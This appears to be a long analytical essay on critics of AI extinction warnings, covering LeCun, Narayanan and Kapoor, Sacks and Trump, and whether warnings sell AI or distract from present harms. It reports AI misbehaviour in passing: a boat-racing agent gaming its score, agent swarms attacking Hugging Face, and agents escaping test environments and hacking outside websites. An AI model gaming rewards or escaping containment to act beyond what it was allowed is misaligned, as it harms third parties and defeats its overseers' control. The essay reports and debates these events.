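Yann LeCun thinks a machine as dangerous as people fear would need a different design from today's language models. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." and that the models available then were less intelligent than a house cat. A cat remembers, plans its jumps and understands how objects move. LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text learns little of this, however much text and computing power it gets. He still expects machines to surpass people one day, and his company is working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

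LeCun also denies that a more intelligent machine would want to take over. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because evolution rewarded it, and that a machine, which didn't evolve, would have this drive only if somebody built it in. This is a good reply to the fear of a power-hungry robot, but it doesn't answer the argument about subgoals, which doesn't assume any desire for power.

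LeCun also alleges regulatory capture. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate most of an espionage campaign. When a US senator reacted with alarm, LeCun told him on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using "dubious studies" to get rid of open-source models. LeCun was still at Meta, which released its models openly and would have suffered from rules against open-source models.

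In June 2026 Irish academics questioned the evidence behind Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could escape human control, according to Brennan (2026), *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*. Others can check whether the evidence is weak, but the word "trick" is a claim about what Anthropic intended. The evidence changed in July, when a swarm of AI agents running OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

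A security expert made a similar complaint in Crilly (2026), *Security expert*, which describes Anthropic as presenting itself as the one AI company people can trust, unlike OpenAI and xAI. A company that warns about its own product may look more honest than its competitors. Ryan Calo described a different commercial motive, which relies on businesses buying AI for fear of being left behind.

Some skeptics about superintelligence still think AI can cause harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to "the eccentric way this small group of companies" pursues AI, and believes innovation could continue with much less collateral damage. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay by Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra, says in its subtitle that AIs "still pose risks".

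Richards and colleagues gave a more cautious reason for setting extinction aside. They were willing to forecast AI's near-term development, but thought the unknowns grow too quickly for anyone to plan around longer forecasts. The same uncertainty is a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety. Their argument is also weaker when the predicted dates are closer, and Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning was about the next six to 12 months.

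### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have written about exaggerated claims about AI since before the pause letter. Their reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, called the letter an example of criti-hype. They objected to the letter's reliance on OpenAI's own claims about GPT-4, because a model's bar exam score is weak evidence of how useful it is in the real world.

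For each danger in the letter, Narayanan and Kapoor described a more mundane one that already existed. The drafters feared a flood of propaganda, but the two were more worried about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without paying them, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. On loss of control, they thought the urgent problem was hackers who could take over an AI assistant and steal its owner's data.

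They also thought that containment, the approach governments take to nuclear weapons, would fail for AI. Language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and one in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted governments to regulate each application separately, under product safety and consumer protection law. They feared that alarm about AI would give companies an excuse to keep their models secret.

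Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* quotes Narayanan calling the letter's questions about machines replacing people "nonsense". It also quotes a tweet in which he accepts them as "valid long-term concerns" but says others have used them to divert attention from present harms.

In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in reply to the extinction statement. They argued that a person using AI maliciously could do whatever a rogue AI could, and much sooner. They also argued that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Since nobody was doing so, they inferred that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off, and concluded that more urgent harms should come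 first.

That inference was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer holds for everyone who warns about AI risk. Evan Hubinger thinks extinction could come within a decade and still works at Anthropic. Applied to people like him, the test raises Vitalik Buterin's question of why they are still building AI.

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and rejected the idea, common to utopian and dystopian writers, that AI is like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report that the essay became the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter, previously called AI Snake Oil, and shifted their focus from present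 harms to the medium-term future. They also explained why they found little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI speeds up its own development and soon becomes superintelligent.

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research needed to build better AI, and plan to test for it regularly.

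The 2025 essay already applied the word "transformative" to technologies they considered normal, so using it now is not a retraction. Their estimate of what AI can do has changed more. In 2023 they complained that the pause letter greatly exaggerated what language models could do, but now they want early warning of how fast the models improve. Their criticism in 2023 was almost exclusively of companies and people who warned about AI. They have since begun to criticise people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

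They still think people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that this will limit AI's effects more than gaps in its abilities will. A model might find promising drugs within days, but clinical trials would still take years. They still distrust benchmarks, because most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, such as getting a program to run. In their own first tests, AI agents had to do open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers rejected the results. They still prefer protecting society to restricting access to models, although they now speak of resilience where they once spoke of product safety.

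Kapoor and colleagues make part of Vinsel's old charge of criti-hype when they observe that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both believe superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. But they don't accuse anyone of selling anything. The remaining disagreement is about speed, and evidence can help to settle it.

The argument's weak point is that slow adoption does not protect against a system that acts without anyone adopting it. A hospital can take ten years to approve an AI doctor, but a swarm of agents can break into computers without anyone's approval. Resilience is the right kind of answer, since better-defended computers are harder for anyone to break into. But whether society can build resilience fast enough depends on how quickly AI improves, so their position relies on forecasts of AI's abilities almost as much as their opponents' does.

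Some critics of AI think the two have conceded too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) contrasts the label "normal technology" with the title of their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*. The old name implies that schools should reject AI, while the new one implies that they will eventually have to accept it, so a teacher who wants to keep AI out of the classroom has reason to resist the new name.

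### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the capture claim in October 2025. He was responding to a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published the day before. The speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature".

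Clark said he was "deeply afraid" and gave an example from his time at OpenAI, where researchers had trained an agent to get the highest score in a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race, because it could score more by driving in circles through the same target, hitting walls and catching fire as it went. Clark thinks a language model trained to be helpful presents the same problem, because its training signal is also an imperfect substitute for what people want. He added that AI was already improving parts of the next generation of AI.

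Ethics scholars would object to the word "creature" because they think such language hides the people responsible. Clark says his argument does not depend on whether AI is sentient. He does not need the word "creature" either, because the boat example supports his argument without it.

In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) reports that on 14 October Sacks responded to Clark's speech by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. As support, he could have cited Clark's line that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But Clark's requests were modest, since he wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

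Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company had publicly backed it, though after the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

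A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts every company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He wrote that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He also said he would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

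The exemption is a strong reply on SB 53, because a law is unlikely to crush small companies that it exempts. It doesn't address the other state bills Sacks had in mind when he spoke of a frenzy. The point about customers is weaker, since a company can want the startups that buy its models to thrive and still prefer that few startups build competing ones. Judging whether Anthropic's lobbying has favoured Anthropic requires checking the record of bills and spending.

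### From the "Doomer Industrial Complex" to the "hoax"

In November 2025 Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to four donors: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. By this account the four had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk and created a "top down" movement with no grassroots.

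Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was the largest donor. It responded that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and sees enormous potential in the technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

The funding is real, and it matters to any estimate of the movement's size based on its number of organisations. But Sacks needed to show that the money had changed public opinion. He cited polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. These polls don't isolate the effect of the money, because the two countries differ in many ways besides effective altruist spending. Adelstein made the better point that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not extinction. If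 a campaign about godlike machines had produced the distrust, one would expect extinction to be a more common worry.

Sacks and Clark in effect made the same accusation against each other. In the speech that provoked Sacks, Clark said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

On 14 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower development, Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The week before Trump's post, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested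 that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

Others in government and business agreed. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage and agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia profits when data centres are built quickly, and stocks had slipped that morning at the prospect of a slowdown. In October the entrepreneur Stephen Messer wrote of the extinction story, in *The death of humanity* (2026), that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". He promised instead "the most magical age in human history", which is closer to what Intemann means by hype than most warnings are.

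Coxon is a counterexample to Messer's "everyone". He left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. The word "hoax" is even harder to defend, because it implies that those who warn know there is no danger. Trump himself asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but calling for such regulation is evidence that they are sincere. Scott Alexander similarly argues that the supposed plots would be bad business.

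The administration had also treated some AI models as dangerous. Trump boasted in the same posts that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News mentions a temporary government ban on one of the company's advanced models. A video published with Crilly's article reports that the government lifted export controls on two Anthropic models after the company added safeguards. These actions contradict Trump's statement that AI needs no guardrail except the president. They can be consistent with his dismissal of a takeover, since an official can fear that foreign hackers will misuse a model without fearing that AI will take over.

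### Where the critics disagree

| Critics | What they say is exaggerated | Who they say gains | Policy they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics scholars | AI's likeness to a mind and its power to overwhelm humanity | AI companies | Stricter rules on present harms |
| Technical skeptics | What language models can do or become | Companies seeking customers, trust or protective rules | No common policy; LeCun defends open models |
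| Narayanan and Kapoor | How fast AI will change society | AI companies, in their 2023 writing | Resilience and reform of institutions |
| Sacks | The danger and the public's fear of it | Anthropic and a network of donors | Little or no regulation |
| Trump | Any threat of an AI takeover | China and his political opponents | Faster development under his own control |

These critics cannot all be right about who benefits. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that also appears as the AI Now Institute's, argued that doomsday talk "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Sacks says fear has caused too much regulation. Trump says the regulation would ruin the companies that ask for it, while Sacks says Anthropic wants it for its own advantage.

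The ethics scholars and Sacks can both be right only if fear produces rules that large companies like and crowds out rules that they dislike. Techdirt took roughly this position in 2023, comparing AI with Facebook's privacy scandals. It argued that people responded to Facebook's misuse of data by asking the company to guard the data better, which left Facebook with more control and its users with less. The analogy is plausible, but it would fit a licence that only a few companies can obtain much better than it fits SB 53.

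### Responsibility for how others use the charge

Direct replies from ethics scholars to Sacks's or Trump's version of the charge are hard to find, but the scholars' earlier work partly answers it. The *Nature* editorial warned that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which benefits technology firms. Competition with China is now among the administration's main arguments against regulation. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument applies as much to an AI enthusiast in the White House as to a researcher worried about AI.

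Others hold the scholars' political allies partly responsible. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that the left has treated AI as something to hate, mock and ignore, and so has ceded the debate about AI's future to the right. The article quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as saying that the left has "completely abdicated" its role. Ethics scholars could fairly reply that they were studying AI's effects on workers and minorities long before most politicians took an interest. But Kagan-Kans and Achiam are talking about the long-range future, which many of these scholars have refused to discuss.

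Trump's repeating the claim does not make it false, and blaming Bender or Gebru for a policy they oppose would be unfair. There is little sign that the administration learned the claim from ethics scholars. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt, and venture capitalists had their own reasons to dislike regulation.

However, the scholars judge extinction warnings partly by their effects, whatever the speaker intends. By that standard, they should also consider the effect on a legislator who hears from several sides that the danger is invented. They can limit the damage by saying what they want governments to do. The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors did this in their reply to the pause letter, which asked for rules as well as attacking hype, though anyone who repeats only the attack leaves the rules out.

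## Whether warning of danger helps to sell AI

Trump assumed that warnings are bad for business when he mocked AI executives for requesting rules that could bankrupt them. Ryan Calo and Richard Seymour think warnings help business. Testing this promotion claim requires looking at how customers, investors and recruits react to warnings.

### Two routes from fear to sales

A company might gain from a warning because listeners infer that its product must be powerful. A weak program could not outwit security engineers, so a model that might do so sounds strong, especially if the company withholds it as too dangerous to release. If many people reason this way, those who have heard the warning should rate the model as more capable than similar people who haven't. But some listeners may conclude that the company tests its products badly, and others may think it is boasting.

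The belief that AI is powerful must also lead customers to buy more, investors to pay more for shares, and more engineers to apply for jobs. But a warning of danger also gives them reasons to hold back. In a hypothetical case, a warning convinces 30 undecided firms that a model is powerful enough to subscribe to, but leads 50 firms that were about to subscribe to wait. The company then has 20 fewer subscribers than it would have had without the warning.

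The second way warnings could help a company's sales is by building trust, since a company that admits dangers may look more honest than its rivals. People would have to trust the company more after the warning and choose it over competitors more often. That could happen even if warnings hurt the industry as a whole. If warnings cut total sales of AI by 10 percent but raised the most cautious company's market share from 30 to 36 percent, that company would sell 8 percent more than before. A fall in AI's popularity is therefore much weaker evidence against the claim that warnings promote Anthropic than against the claim that they promote AI in general.

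Both routes work best when listeners believe the warning. A warning that sounds like a sales pitch therefore promotes AI poorly, while one from someone who gave up a fortune by resigning may promote it very well. Evidence that the speaker is sincere counts strongly against the claim that warnings are meant to sell AI, but if anything it makes the claim that they help to sell it more plausible.

### The warnings of September 2026

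Jacob Coxon gave a warning of this kind when he resigned from Anthropic, losing his shares. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. He announced his departure on X on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

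Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, not fake. Researchers who see the hazards keep working, he thought, because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone, and he left the industry altogether.

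He tried to answer the hype charge in advance. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and said that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same post, he told readers not to underestimate the power of the technology, a message that could also help to sell it.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Hubinger's post would be an unusual way to sell AI, because he made the technology sound extremely powerful but also told customers that Anthropic does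 not know how to control what it is trying to build. His candour might win some trust, but it could just as easily scare buyers away.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts that said similar things. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Politicians also reacted quickly this time. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

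The chief executives soon joined in. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Dario Amodei published a long essay asking the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing down AI development, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Over the following weeks, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI described alarming scenarios in essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations. They called their most advanced models dangerous and wanted governments to regulate the models and independent testers to examine them before release.

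### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Garance Burke wrote that the warnings could bring them money from the share listings and political influence before the midterm elections in November. Burke added that the companies had treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies also appeared to want public favour and a say in how they would be overseen.

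An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. These replies are mainly evidence about the companies' motives. If Anthropic asked for regulation long before it planned a listing, it did not first make the request to promote the listing, but investors in 2026 could still have found the request attractive. A real pause is harder to explain as promotion because it delays the next product. However, it might reassure investors who fear an accident, and how much it sets the company back depends on how long it lasts.

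The timing also fits more than one explanation. Coxon, rather than Anthropic, chose when to resign. A company that wanted to exploit his post would have spoken up that week, but so would a worried chief executive who suddenly had the public's attention.

The case that warnings bring AI companies prestige is a little stronger. Altman attended a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, and six days later Amodei stood by outside the West Wing while Trump briefed reporters after a meeting with AI executives. Few business leaders get such access. But the heads of companies this large would probably have got these meetings without the warnings, and Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier.

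Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of danger can promote AI even when they are made in good faith. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, allows that the risks may be real and the people describing them sincere. But he argues that the same statement can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that the warnings of Coxon and Amodei are part of the sale "intentional or not". He reasons that companies hoping for listings worth a trillion dollars need investors to believe they own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He adds that a machine capable of that can surely handle routine tasks such as e-mail.

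The joke shows where the argument is weak. A model that can break into computer networks is not necessarily a reliable secretary, and many people would not want to give a model that might ignore its operators access to their email. Businesses have to care whether a model is reliable as well as capable, because they are liable for what their software does.

Serazio also observes that the pause letter gave similar warnings in March 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. This order of events fits the promotion claim, but the growing use of ChatGPT also gave investors a good reason to spend, whether or not they had heard of the letter. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, though Pew changed the question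 slightly in the last year.

Some of Serazio's own research is evidence against this view. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. Companies pay a great deal for these advertisements, so if fear sold chatbots to households, one would expect them to use it there. Warnings could still work on investors, who are buying a share of future profits rather than help with everyday tasks.

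### What the public thinks of the warnings

In an online poll for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, the London polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the motives of AI leaders who warn of human extinction. About half thought the leaders genuinely believe it, and 26 percent thought the statements were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). If respondents had to choose one answer, anyone who agreed with Serazio that a warning can be both sincere and marketing would have had trouble with the question.

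The 26 percent of respondents who suspect marketing are the least likely to be influenced by it. If warnings do make AI seem powerful, they probably do so mostly among the half who think the speakers are sincere.

In the same poll, 17 percent of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Given a choice, 48 percent said AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue for its benefits.

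There seems to be little public trust for warnings to turn into sales. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent trusted them a lot. This is compatible with the *Politico* result, because a person can believe that Amodei is frightened and still not trust him with the technology. Hubinger had just given a reason for that attitude. But the question covered AI leaders as a group, so it cannot show whether Anthropic gained trust relative to its rivals.

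Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a collection of open-ended answers, offers a small hint that warning of danger may have helped. Several respondents praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses of its models, and one mentioned its refusal to give in to the White House. However, they were praising a refusal, and turning down a customer does more to earn trust than publishing an essay about danger.

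### Did warnings turn people against AI?

AI has become less popular as warnings about it have multiplied, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were good advertising for AI in general. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, partly blames the industry's "fearmongering", which he thinks has alienated a large part of the population. He also mentions jobs, the environment, creativity and human connection, so on his account the warnings are only one of several causes.

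The longest series of comparable figures comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent by early August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline).

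The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all happened within those eight months, so the warnings may have contributed to the change. But many people also first tried a chatbot in that period, or first read that one might take their job, and the survey results do not show how much each of these mattered.

Since then the number of warnings has grown, but the overall figure has hardly changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts it at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Only adults under 30 became steadily more worried, with the share rising from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, which may explain more of the change than fear of extinction does.

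All of this happened before September 2026, so later polls are needed to measure the effect of that month's warnings. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to protect workers.

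The 64 percent figure made headlines after the month's alarm, but people had given much the same answer before it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent said "too quickly" in February, and YouGov (2026) cites a poll from early May in which 71 percent did. The February survey also let people say they were unsure, and 16 percent did. Of those with an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 65 percent in late September. Because the wording differed, we can't safely conclude that worry fell, but these polls don't show a jump.

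Other polls differ on how much changed. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its March poll. An NBC News survey that ended on 3 March found that 46 percent of voters already viewed AI negatively and 26 percent favourably (The Washington Times, 2026). However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found rising concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

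The answers also depend on which options the pollster offers. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll from the same week, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered both options, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The 48 percent who supported a pause in *Politico*'s poll probably include many people who would have preferred a slowdown.

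Lichtenberg instead attributes the reception of Coxon's post to existing public anger about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. If he is right, much of the hostility came before the warning and helped it spread. The polls would then be weaker evidence that warnings drive people away from AI, but they still do not support the idea that warnings make AI popular.

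Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. This one could have spread both the belief that AI is dangerous and the belief that it is immensely powerful. The promotion claim depends on the second belief, but the polls above mostly measure the first.

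### Dislike and demand

Unfavourable polls cannot refute the claim that warnings help to sell AI, because demand can rise while opinion worsens. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, although more of them expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. Daily use at work rose from 15 percent in April 2025 to 23 percent in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Rising use doesn't confirm the claim either, because the models have improved and some employers want their employees to use them.

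Even believing that AI will likely cause human extinction may have little effect on what people do. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the beginning of June. In the poll, 27 percent considered human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. If people can hold this belief without changing their political priorities, they can presumably also keep paying for chatbots.

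Business buyers have different concerns. Calo's point about the fear of being left behind is plausible for a chief executive who wants a strategy, but less so for the security department that has to approve the purchase. The Associated Press lists recent incidents in which the laboratories' agents escaped their test environments and hacked outside websites. To a bank, such an incident is evidence both that the agents are skilled and that their maker could not contain them. Whether the bank buys depends on which matters more to it, and a survey of the general public can't show that.

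A call for a slowdown suggests to investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which makes a company that owns it more valuable. But it also suggests that governments or the companies themselves may delay new products, which makes the company less valuable. Stocks slipped on 14 September after Amodei's essay, which is some evidence that investors gave more weight to possible delays that morning. However, a single day's prices reflect many other things, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed. A warning that asks for no slowdown might instead raise a company's value, and Anthropic's statement to investors in its S-1 about faster progress is close to this kind of warning.

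There is less evidence about how warnings affect recruits than about how they affect other groups. A warning may attract engineers who want to work on the most powerful systems and safety researchers who want to make them less dangerous, but it may also drive some away. Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, although they apparently agreed about the danger.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

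An experiment could isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to a randomly chosen group of people and not to the rest. Polls taken before and after a warning can't do this, because too much else happens in the meantime. The experiment would need separate samples of consumers, people who buy software for businesses, and professional investors. All of them would read about the same real model, but the researchers would vary which true statements they saw.

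| Version | Results of capability tests | Warning that the model might escape control |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not shown | None |
| B | Not shown | From the company |
| C | Shown | None |
| D | Shown | From the company |
| E | Shown | From a professor with no stake in the company |

Comparing B with A would test whether a warning makes people think a model is more capable. Comparing D with C is more important. If readers of D are keener on the model than readers of C, the danger itself attracts them, as Serazio's argument implies. If the warning helps in B but not in D, it only substitutes for information about what the model can do, and publishing test results would remove the advantage. Comparing D with E would show whether a company gains trust by issuing the warning itself. When testing investors, the researchers should add a version in which the company also calls for an industry-wide slowdown,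 to separate the effects of the two messages.

The participants should rate how capable the model is and how much they trust the company, and then make a choice with real consequences. Consumers could choose between a month's subscription and its price in cash. Business buyers could decide whether to book a trial for their own firm, and investors could divide real money among several technology companies.

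If half the readers of one version choose the subscription, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They could afford to recruit that many consumers. Professional investors are harder to recruit, so the researchers might get only 200 per version, which would let them reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

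Nearly everyone in such an experiment will already have heard that AI might destroy humanity. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more warning, and might miss an impression of power that has built up since 2023. Company records from around the time of Coxon's resignation could help, because the companies did not choose its date. Researchers could compare new subscriptions, cancellations and job applications at Anthropic and OpenAI in the weeks before and after 8 September with those at Google, where he had not worked and which he had not accused. They would have to look closely at the first few days, before Amodei's essay extended the warning to the whole industry.

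## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Ethics scholars and the editors of *Nature* had made a similar argument in 2023. Data centres are a weak example of an ignored harm, because local opposition had already blocked or delayed dozens of them in 2026. But a well-known harm can still get less attention than it would have without the warnings.

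### The argument's two premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set the claim out as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
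- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Both premises are largely empirical. The first is true only if each effect exists and talk of extinction caused it. The second depends on whether attention and money given to one kind of harm would otherwise have gone to the other.

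Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry more simply. Executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, and those in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google's chief executive called the biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

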